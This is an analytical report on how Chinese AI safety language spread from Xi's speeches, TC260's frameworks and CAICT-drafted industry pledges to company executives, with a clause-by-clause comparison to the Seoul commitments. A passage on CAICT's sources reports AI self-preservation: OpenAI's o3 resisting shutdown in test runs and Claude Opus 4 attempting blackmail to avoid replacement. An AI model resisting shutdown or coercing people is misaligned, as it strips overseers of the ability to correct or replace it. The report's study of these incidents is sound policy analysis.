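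Xi's remarks after the lecture take up six paragraphs. In the first he called AI a strategic technology and admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies. He then asked for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software. In the third he turned to applications, saying China should use its plentiful data and complete industrial system to upgrade old industries and start new ones, with companies in the lead. In the fourth he promised help through taxes, government procurement and intellectual property rules, and wanted AI taught at every stage of education. The last is about international cooperation.

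Only the fifth paragraph is about risk, and it has two sentences. In the first, Xi said AI brings "unprecedented development opportunities, but also unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese is slightly less repetitive, and refers to opportunities that have never existed before and risks that nobody has met before. In the second, he asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards, and to build a system for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, ending with the formula from 2018.

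Analysts disagreed about how much weight to give those two sentences. Singer called them Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Concordia AI found that no Chinese government text had previously called AI's risks "unprecedented", and rated the monitoring and warning system among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level document. But Wagner and Zhou, who have ties to Concordia AI, concluded that Xi was amplifying existing policy without changing its direction. They also doubted that he would speed up the standards bodies, which already had detailed work plans.

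Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. She found no mention of language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition, which weren't the fields booming at the time. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the passage about chips was the important one, and read it as a response to American export controls. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute argued that officials would tacitly support AGI if it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms, contrary to the common belief that the Party would block it for fear of losing control of it.

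Singer's forecast, the easiest of these to check, held up poorly over the following year, and Wagner and Zhou were closer. TC260 revised its voluntary Framework, the legislature passed an article that mostly promotes AI, and the binding rules on human-like AI services arrived 12 months after the session.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

Three months later, WAIC published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its opening repeats several phrases from the April session, describing AI as an "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. It also adds fairness to the old formula, which becomes "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness".

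The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points. The first five concern growth: seizing AI's opportunities, innovation, use across industries, digital infrastructure, and an open ecosystem. Points 6 to 9 cover data, energy, technical standards, and the use of AI in public services. Point 10 covers safety. The last three cover a United Nations agreement on digital technology, help for developing countries, and dialogue between companies, researchers, and governments.

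Each of the six sentences in Point 10 of the Global AI Governance Action Plan begins "We need to". The plan calls on countries to "conduct timely risk assessment of AI", manage AI by category and tier, and build a "risk testing and evaluation system". It also calls for them to share information about threats, better protect personal data, and do more research into "interpretability, transparency, and safety". Countries should also be able to trace AI services, according to the plan, "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies".

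The Global AI Governance Action Plan also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities (point 5) and regular safety assessments of AI in public services (point 9). In point 12, the plan suggests that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. This could be its most practical idea, because a developing country without its own testing laboratory could rely on another country's.

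None of the 13 points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan mentions loss of control, weapons of mass destruction or models that deceive their testers. The closest the plan comes is the word "controllability" in its opening, but it doesn't explain who should control what. Ten months earlier, TC260 had published an entry on AI that seizes control from humans, so ignorance can't explain the omission.

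The plan's intended readers explain much of its general wording. It appeals to "all parties", and its principles include respect for national sovereignty and alignment with development goals. On the day it came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai (Geopolitechs, 2025). China was looking for partners, many of them governments that have few data centres and train no advanced models. To be acceptable to almost any government, the plan sets no thresholds, names no culprits and relies on verbs such as "explore", "promote" and "encourage".

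Zhang Jun was also addressing foreigners when he spoke of losing control, but he was at a Security Council meeting about AI's dangers to peace, whereas the Action Plan was an invitation to share in AI's benefits. A year later, Yao and colleagues (2026) described this emphasis on benefits as a general one in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. They call security a bottom line that countries must still hold, but find that capacity building and access have moved up the agenda. They also point out that Western governments had played down safety at the summits in Paris and India.

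### What Xi added in 2026

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, fusion power, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, gave the lecture. According to the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi told officials to balance development and security and to "guard against related risks".

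The same passage is much more specific in the full speech, published later as Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026). Xi repeated the phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response, and gave examples of the new risks: technology out of control (*jishu shikong*), ethical breakdown and the misuse of data. He was talking about all the future industries, and the remark comes in the last of his five points, but he used the word *shikong* in front of the country's leaders.

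The difference between the two versions also casts doubt on some of the analysis of April 2025. Toner based part of her reading on what the April summary left out, though she warned that it was only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking. The January summary reduced loss of control to "related risks". The April summary may have omitted similar details, so readers can't tell from Xinhua's text whether Xi discussed advanced AI systems that day.

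Xi's public tone on AI risk changed in July. On 8 July he told a national gathering of scientists in Beijing that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a note from the research firm Trivium China, described the change as one from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

Nine days later, Xi gave his speech at WAIC, making four points on open innovation, risk, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. On risk, he said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He repeated the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, this time listing laws first, and added the 2023 Initiative's phrase about always keeping AI under human control. He ended the point by objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their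 own security above everyone else's. This complaint, clearly about American policy, takes up a sizeable part of his short passage on risk.

Xi mentioned loss of control near the end, in a sentence about the speed of AI development. In the official English version, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese version ties this more closely to the pace of the technology, so that the faster AI advances, the more promptly those measures have to improve. Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had spoken of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

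She doubts, however, that he meant what AI safety researchers call misalignment, where a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. She sees one hint of it in the word "inherent", which suggests flaws in the models' design. But the day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay with a wider idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Someone who stops thinking because a chatbot does it for them would have lost control in this sense, even if the chatbot worked perfectly.

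Xi probably took "inherent" and "secondary" from TC260, a standards committee, although such language usually passes from the leadership down. The Chinese words he used, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, also name the Framework's inherent and derivative classes, and TC260 had used both since 2025. Xi left out the Framework's application class, but the "abuses and malicious use" he mentioned next would belong there.

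The Party's media took up the risk passage quickly. Within two days Xinhua had written a commentary that used Xi's heading for the second point as its title, and on 22 July 党建网 printed the passage directly below the April 2025 passage. Howard Wang judges a phrase's importance by where it comes from and who repeats it, and by that test the wording had become important.

Not every official statement on AI mentioned loss of control, though. On 30 July the Politburo met to plan the economy for the rest of the year. In its sentence on AI, quoted in *此行间* (2026), a Harbin broadcaster's explainer, it called for the "AI Plus" programme, new forms of the smart economy and a better system of AI governance. The new Five-Year Plan seems to have a similar emphasis, since Yao and colleagues single out its strategy for joint innovation in models, chips, cloud services and applications. In October, Vice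 Premier Ding Xuexiang discussed AI with foreign business leaders, including Tim Cook. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI and of "common security". The report doesn't mention loss of control.

### Short formulas and few categories

The leaders' texts contain a handful of phrases that carry the highest authority and fit into a single sentence. A company executive can use them in a ten-minute speech, which is too short to recite the Framework's risk list. The table gives the main phrases in a literal translation, alongside the official English of the July 2026 speech.

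| Phrase | Chinese | When leaders used it | Official English in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, reliable and controllable | 安全、可靠、可控 | 2018, April 2025, July 2026 | "safe, secure and controllable" |
| Equal weight on development and security | 发展和安全并重 | October 2023, July 2026 | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| Technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 | April 2025, January 2026, July 2026 | "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response" |
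| Inherent and derivative risks | 内生和衍生风险 | July 2026 | "inherent and secondary risks" |
| Always under human control | 始终处于人类控制之下 | October 2023, July 2026 | "always under human control" |
| Prevent loss of control | 防范失控 | July 2026 | "forestall loss of control" |

The official translation in the English column uses "secure" where the Chinese has "reliable", so a search for "safe, reliable and controllable" won't find the phrase. The translation also loses the pairing of development with security. Xi gave the two equal weight in Chinese, but the English version makes him sound mainly concerned with safety. In the same paragraph, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which is closer to the Chinese formula and milder than Zhang Jun's 2023 image of a runaway horse.

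Pairing development with security lets companies mention risk without seeming to oppose growth. An executive can announce a larger model and then promise to balance development and security, and both statements follow the Party line. The leaders' texts are much less helpful to engineers. Xi said that AI has inherent and secondary risks, but he didn't say what they are, how to test for them or who should do the testing, so firms have to turn to TC260 for those details.

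### Real concern or a minor clause

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, presents opposite impressions from analysts who attended the conference. Triolo, who had paid more attention to chips the year before, called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking". A leading AI safety researcher had joked to him that the remarks "could have been written by me".

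By contrast, people close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from the AI companies' priorities, although some safety institutes had begun to take an interest in it. He advises American negotiators to propose joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons, because proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress. Loke, writing in the same collection, thinks openness was central to all four of Xi's points, including the one about risk.

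Triolo's and Graylin's accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a leader can worry about a risk that his officials have barely begun to manage. Triolo was writing mainly about Xi's words and the growing community of safety researchers, while Graylin was reporting on the daily work of regulators and companies.

MIRI goes further than Triolo and presents the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, which is stronger than what Xi said. In a speech mostly about development and cooperation, he asked for measures to prevent loss of control but didn't say how likely it was. MIRI has a better example in Xi's meeting with President Biden in November 2024, because there the two leaders went beyond general phrases about safety and made a commitment about a particular danger, agreeing that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons.

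China also had good diplomatic reasons to sound worried in July 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, China has to engage with other countries' fears if it wants to lead. Xi was also due to meet President Trump in September. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic.

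Xi's January speech is the best evidence that the safety language wasn't all for show. He spoke of technology out of control at a closed Politburo meeting, and the first public summary left the phrase out. Leaders trying to impress foreigners would usually publicize such a remark. But it was only one clause in a speech about industrial growth, and Xi didn't single out AI.

How the government regulates AI companies would be better evidence of its concern about risk than another speech. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on which models companies may publish. At the time of the conference, though, Triolo found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the country's most capable tester, had the legal power to demand access to a company's model before release. If China's leaders thought loss of control was urgent,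 establishing that power is one of the first things they would want to do. Their texts so far fit a growth policy in which risk remains secondary, although the language on it has become longer and more specific.

The dates of these statements help show where executives may have got their safety language. An executive who talked about "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2024 was using a phrase the Party had approved six years earlier. One who said around then that AI must stay under human control may have been repeating the 2023 Initiative. But an executive who warned of "loss of control" in 2024 or 2025 can't have taken the term from any known public statement by Xi about AI, and perhaps found it in the Framework or in foreign research.

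## The safety commitments Chinese companies have signed

Chinese AI companies adopt official safety language most directly by signing it. A state-backed body writes a text, invites companies to sign it and publishes their names, so the companies endorse language that someone else may have written. In Chinese AI safety, AIIA usually collects the signatures and CAICT does the drafting.

AIIA published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry in May 2019, well before the chatbot boom. The draft already contained the phrase "secure/safe and controllable", according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Recommendations from AIIA's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The commitments in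 an AIIA pledge may therefore later become law.

Calling the commitments "voluntary" may understate the state's role. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that the alliance has 1,439 member organisations and that a former vice-minister of industry chairs its strategic committee. At that meeting, an official from the same ministry set out priorities for the industry, including stronger self-regulation.

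### Six promises and 17 companies

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (December 2024) has a short preamble and six clauses. Under clause I, each company commits to set up a safety team with a named leader, manage risk over a model's whole life, choose "realistic safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions when it releases a model openly. Clause II covers testing before a release or update. Experts attack the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), and the company checks how reliably it works in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

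Clauses III and IV deal with more traditional security. Companies promise to protect training data from tampering and customers' data from leaks, to run simulated break-ins against their own infrastructure, and to prepare an emergency response. Clause V commits them to telling the public what a model can do, what it is suitable for, and what its limits and risks are. Clause VI commits them to researching frontier safety and sharing the findings.

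Loss of control appears only once, in clause VI, where companies promise to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents and embodied AI. They don't promise to prevent anything in particular, and none of the clauses mentions weapons, self-replication or models that deceive their testers.

The 17 signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine. The others are Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 01.AI, the security firm 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Moonshot is the most obvious absentee. The alliance did not publish a list of the companies it asked, so it is unclear whether Moonshot declined or was never asked.

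Descriptions of this text sometimes overstate its commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the signatories as promising continuous testing that includes "alignment checks", or tests for misalignment, but none of the six clauses contains that phrase.

### What came from Seoul and what from TC260

The clauses could have come from Framework 1.0, which TC260 had published three months before, or from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies had accepted that May. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others.

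The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. They were to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't bring its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* emphasized that a Chinese company had agreed to this. The commitments also list good practices, such as red-teaming and public reporting of a model's limitations, many of which go back to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

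Singer believes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text, citing similar promises and some identical language. Comparing the two texts supports his view for some clauses.

Clause I is closer to the Seoul commitments. Companies agreed in Seoul to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to safety, whereas TC260's 20 guidelines for developers and service providers don't include setting up a safety team. The line about open-source precautions has no match in either document. The Seoul companies promised to protect unreleased weights, and TC260 didn't warn about open models until nine months after the Chinese companies signed. This is a small hint that the companies, or CAICT on their behalf, were ahead of TC260 on a subject close to their business.

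Clause II could have come from either TC260's advice or the Seoul text. TC260's advice on regular testing covers much of the clause but doesn't use the term "red-teaming", which is prominent in the Seoul text. The companies that signed the Seoul text test for "severe and novel threats", while the Chinese signatories focus on whether a model reasons well enough to be useful in a hospital or a bank.

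Clauses III and IV appear to have Chinese origins. The Seoul text doesn't mention poisoned training data or users' privacy, both of which TC260 covered at length, and its cybersecurity commitment is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model. TC260 also called for emergency plans, drills and uninterrupted service, and clause IV takes a similar approach.

The origin of clause V is harder to determine. Companies in Seoul promised to report a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. TC260 asked providers to publicise capabilities, limitations, target users and use cases, and to put warnings in their service agreements. Clause V covers capabilities, limitations and fields of use, and, like TC260's text, it mentions service agreements. TC260 could have taken the first three items from abroad, since the Seoul text is four months older than Framework 1.0.

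Clause VI contains the best evidence of borrowing from Seoul. The companies at Seoul agreed to build frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", and the Chinese companies promise to contribute to "the most pressing challenges faced by society". A promise to do good is an odd way to end a list of safety measures, so two drafters are unlikely to have thought of it independently. But the clause's reference to control can't have come from Seoul, because the Seoul text doesn't mention loss of control. TC260 had grouped discrimination and uncontrollable AI together as "ethical risks", and clause VI also lists them side by side.

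| Clause (December 2024) | Framework 1.0 | Seoul commitments | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Safety team, risk management | Life-cycle protection, no team | Assigned roles, life-cycle risk assessment | Foreign |
| II. Testing | Regular tests, sandboxes, reports | Red-teaming before release | Both |
| III. Data | Poisoning, leaks, privacy | Nothing on training or user data | Chinese |
| IV. Infrastructure | Secure platforms, emergency plans | Protection of unreleased weights | Chinese |
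| V. Transparency | Capabilities, limits, service agreements | Capabilities, limits, suitable uses | Both |
| VI. Frontier research | Discrimination, uncontrollable AI | Societal risks, the world's challenges | Both |

The biggest difference is that the Chinese text does not commit companies to withholding a model that crosses a published risk threshold. Suppose a company finds, a week before launch, that its new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and that no filter reliably stops it. A company that had kept its Seoul promises would have a published threshold for this and would have to hold the model back. A company that had signed only the Chinese text would have tested the model, compared the result with a baseline of its own choosing and told the public about the risk, but the six clauses would still allow it to launch.

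Singer suggests that red lines seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. CAICT also leaves the red lines out when it describes the Seoul text to Chinese readers. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry, says that the signatories promised to complete specified tests before release, but it omits the thresholds and the promise not to deploy.

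The shared-source explanation therefore holds for part of the text. However, 16 of the 17 companies had not signed the original commitments in Seoul, and the foreign wording reached their pledges through CAICT, a state institute. They may have been repeating CAICT's language while CAICT repeated the Seoul text. Only Zhipu had signed the original, seven months earlier.

The idea of having a pledge also has a Chinese precedent. In Framework 1.0, TC260 asked industry associations to write self-regulation conventions "that exceed regulatory requirements", and AIIA produced one within three months. But AIIA answers to a different ministry and had been writing pledges since 2019, so TC260 may just have been describing what the alliance already did.

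### July 2025: misuse comes in, control goes out

On 26 July 2025, the day the Global AI Governance Action Plan appeared, CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui presented a revised version of the commitments at WAIC. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute joined him on stage. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has seven clauses, and the first five are almost the same as in the earlier version.

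The drafters rewrote clause VI so that signatories would "prevent potential risks" of AI systems in frontier fields being abused "in high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, and "prevent" is a firmer verb than "assess". But the drafters also removed the mentions of bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements", agents and embodied AI. Xi had repeated "safe, reliable and controllable" three months earlier. If CAICT had been copying the leadership closely, it would have added "controllable" to the pledge rather than deleting "uncontrollable", the only related word.

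Clause VII is new and deals with international cooperation, public education and the "intelligence divide" between those who have AI and those who don't. TC260 had used the same term in Framework 1.0, where it also encouraged companies to share their best practices abroad. The Action Plan also emphasizes help for developing countries.

CAICT seems to have had foreign readers in mind. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society (*shehui xinren*), while the English version has "the trust of the international community". The effort had some success. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the International AI Safety Report highlighted the 17 companies' commitments alongside Framework 2.0.

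Who signed the July text is less clear than most accounts suggest. Zhang and colleagues count five new signatories. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. A reader commenting under the article called it highly misleading, arguing that the July text was a plan for future work and that no company had yet signed it.

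The July text came out without a list of companies, in the name of CnAISDA's members, which are mostly research bodies. In January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories (17 plus five newcomers) to the December 2024 commitments and said only that it had "released" the July text. The five newcomers may therefore have joined the older pledge. Either way, DeepSeek is still on the 2024 list, and its absence in July is weak evidence that the company had lost interest in safety.

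### Pledges about agents

AIIA addressed agents again in early February 2026, when 13 companies signed a set of agent safety commitments. Concordia AI reports the number of signatories but not their names or the clauses they signed. It cites the commitments as proof that the alliance was working on agents before OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through China that winter and prompted warnings from the cybersecurity authorities and the security ministry.

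TC260 gave agents their own group of risks seven months later, in Framework 3.0. Industry pledges addressed agents well before the main state framework did, especially if one counts the mention of agents in the December 2024 text. This doesn't show that TC260 got the idea from the companies, since every developer was selling agents by 2026 and TC260 had its own 90-page report on them by that spring.

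In July 2026, a larger group of companies signed a narrower pact, on how AI agents collect, process and use personal data. The China Internet Association, another industry body, drafted it, and Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to join, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Companies have dealt with rules on personal data for years, so they probably found this pact easier to sign than one on AI that escapes human control.

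### Wording that arrives with the paperwork

Safety pledges are voluntary, but CAC's Interim Measures of 2023 require companies to register a public chatbot and pass a security assessment before launch if its model could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company has to show that the model meets the political requirements, avoids discrimination and respects individuals' rights.

A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into 31 categories of risk and sets numerical criteria for the tests. The categories cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to pass the assessment has a strong reason to organise its testing by these categories, which are then likely to appear in its internal documents. Zhang and colleagues find that rules of this kind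 are not mainly aimed at catastrophes, so registration can explain why a company writes about "content safety" but not why it writes about loss of control.

In September 2025 TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. It divides the response into the four phases, from prevention to recovery, that China already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. The guide isn't binding either, but companies need some format for their emergency plans, and this one uses the same terms as officials do.

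The newest compulsory requirement is ethics review. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", and Concordia AI notes that the final version dropped this condition. A company can hire an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and the same centre can't do both reviews for one project. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes the ethics rules, along with recent rules on agents and human-like AI, as part of a move from broad principles to detailed operating rules.

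CAICT, which wrote the companies' safety pledge, will also provide much of the detail for ethics reviews. It and another state institute plan to write the standards for ethics risk assessments, committees and reviewers, and CAICT is considering setting up its own review centre.

CAICT also runs voluntary tests of models through a benchmark it launched with AIIA in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, companies register, CAICT runs the tests and issues certificates, and the published results are mostly anonymous. In July 2025 CAICT tested the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable risk", the lowest-risk grade. "Controllable" has yet another meaning here, so a company whose model earned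 this grade could call it controllable even though the test had little to do with whether people could switch it off.

In February 2026, version 2.0 of the benchmark added a section on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But according to Concordia AI, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and the first results were for agents on phones and other devices.

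CAICT took its evidence for these risks largely from abroad. Its January 2026 report cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 runs. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 tried to use blackmail to avoid being replaced. TC260 described similar incidents in Framework 3.0 eight months later. A Chinese company, CAICT and TC260 could all sound alike on models that disobey because they had read the same few foreign experiments.

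### What the companies have done since

In July 2025, seven months after the first signatures, 18 companies published accounts of how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments. CAICT counts 43 practices in areas such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. That averages between two and three practices per company, for a pledge with six clauses. CAICT describes verification as future work and suggests that testing could confirm whether the disclosures are true.

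To illustrate how a company can set limits for ordinary risks, CAICT's report uses Alibaba, which has compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it uses OpenAI. CAICT had good reason to showcase a Chinese signatory there, so it probably didn't have a good example of one.

Chinese companies did worse on the Seoul commitments. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, eight months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework. They refer to "signatories" in the plural, so at least one other Chinese company had joined Zhipu by then. They also describe compliance elsewhere as patchy. The reader who objected to their article cited the July 2025 disclosures, but those don't answer the criticism because they concern the Chinese pledge, which doesn't require thresholds.

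Chinese companies may be doing some safety work that they don't publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks without publishing the results. The three companies that answered a safety survey were Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). DeepSeek didn't reply, but neither did Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, so its failure to reply is weak evidence about Chinese companies in particular.

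The nearest Chinese equivalent of what Seoul required came from a laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. The two organizations offer it as a template that developers can adopt voluntarily. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still urging Chinese regulators to make such policies mandatory.

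More recent signs are mixed. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Headlines in its newsletter for September and October mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot was not among the 17 companies that signed in December 2024.

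## What Chinese AI executives say about risk, compared with the official texts

A company's signature on an industry pledge is weak evidence of what its leaders think, because CAICT wrote the text. In a speech or panel discussion, leaders can choose their own words or leave out risk.

The remarks in this section come from leaders and senior researchers at eight companies. Most of them spoke at one of three events: a conference in Shandong in June 2023, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, and a technical summit in Beijing in January 2026. The 2023 remarks are useful because they predate the Framework. The sample is small and not random. It doesn't include Joe Tsai of Alibaba, Zhang Peng of Z.ai, Yan Junjie of MiniMax or Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek, and it has only 2023 remarks from Robin Li, Pony Ma and Zhou Hongyi. These gaps don't show that any of them has been silent on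 AI risk. The sample stops in August 2026, before executives such as Huawei's Eric Xu responded to an American call to slow AI.

Larger collections have a different bias. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), researchers searched in Chinese for common terms for extreme AI risks, giving priority to senior professors, experts at leading AI companies, and officials and their advisers. They focused on statements that acknowledged such risks. A collection like this can show that some prominent people in China worry about extreme risks, but not how common the worry is, because an executive who dismissed the risks would probably be left out.

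Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is the only leader whose silence is well documented. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral in November 2025, neither he nor DeepSeek had commented publicly on the company's success that January, and his only public appearance since then had been at a televised meeting between Xi and business leaders in February.

### Official phrases in 2023

On 26 June 2023 the heads of Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and 360 spoke at the Shandong conference, part of the World Internet Conference. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, posted a photograph of the three "pals" and wrote that they saw "eye to eye".

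Robin Li's speech contains the clearest match with a state text. The journalist Ma Qing reports in *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023) that Li called for legal frameworks, institutional systems and ethical standards to ensure AI's healthy development. Xi had already asked for the same three things, in the same order and for the same purpose, at the Politburo's first study session on AI in October 2018. Li was almost certainly echoing the Party, because a match this long is unlikely to be a coincidence, the setting was official, and no foreign text is an obvious source.

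*AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses 'See Eye to Eye'* (Lv and Liu, 2023) reports that Li also told the audience developers needed a mechanism for tolerating flaws and correcting errors, to keep regulation and development in balance. Li used the official phrase to ask regulators for patience while agreeing with them in principle. CAC issued its rules on generative AI the month after his remarks.

Zhou said that models like ChatGPT must be "secure, reliable, controllable, easy to use, and universal". The first three terms repeat the Party's 2018 formulation in the same order, while the last two could be ordinary marketing terms. This is another echo of official language, though an easy one for Zhou, whose company sells security software. Zhang Yong, who ran Alibaba's cloud business, said only that safe and reliable AI had become the industry consensus. Almost any cloud provider might say that,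 so his words are much weaker evidence of such an echo.

All three men spoke 15 months before TC260 published Framework 1.0, so they can't have learned the official language from it.

Pony Ma wrote in a company report on social value the same year that technology must be "people-centred", according to Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of "huge pain" ahead as AI advances*. Tencent was still testing its Hunyuan model internally, so he was writing some months before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for a people-centred approach to AI. Ma probably took the term from the Party, which had been calling its policies people-centred for years, so his earlier use of it doesn't show that he shaped the Initiative.

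Executives also gave their own opinions at official events. Five weeks before the Shandong conference, Li told a congress in Tianjin that humanity's greatest danger was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. He added that large models would create jobs without reducing employment, as China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) reports. The Party's leaders were calling for attention to both risk and innovation that spring, so the view that stagnation was the greater danger was Li's own.

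Later examples in this group are mostly about growth or cooperation. In March 2024, after OpenAI showed its video model Sora, experts and company executives at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference on the island of Hainan, said that only global cooperation could keep AI safe and beneficial. *Experts, execs stress responsible AI* (Cheng, 2024) presents this as a response to "AI anxiety" in the Chinese industry. The call for cooperation is consistent with the Initiative, but also with most government statements about AI at conferences.

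Alibaba's Eddie Wu followed a state text more closely in late 2025. At an opening ceremony, he expressed full confidence in the State Council's target of over 90% adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2030, according to LINE Today. He then described the huge computing infrastructure that Alibaba was building. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so its commercial interest in the target would be enough to explain Wu's enthusiasm, without fear of the government.

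### DeepSeek's warning about jobs

DeepSeek sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to the government-organised Wuzhen conference on 7 November 2025. He shared the stage with leaders of five other companies from the group known as the "six little dragons".

Asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI to progress, Chen gave a forecast about work. He said AI would be a great help to people in the short term but might be good enough to threaten jobs in five to ten years. In ten to 20 years, he said, it could take over the rest of people's work, and technology companies would then have to act as society's "defender". DIGITIMES describes this as a three-stage framework for AI and humanity. Chen said he was extremely positive about the technology but negative about its possible impact on society.

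Job losses belong to the Framework's derivative class, and TC260 had covered them in version 2.0 less than two months earlier, when it predicted that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly. The timing and the official audience are consistent with Chen echoing that text, but his wording is not. He gave dates, which TC260 did not, and predicted the end of nearly all human work. "Defender" isn't one of the official formulations either. The fourth check also counts against an echo, because AI researchers around the world had been discussing mass unemployment for years. Chen's warning fits one of TC260's categories, whether or not he knew it, but the forecast was his own.

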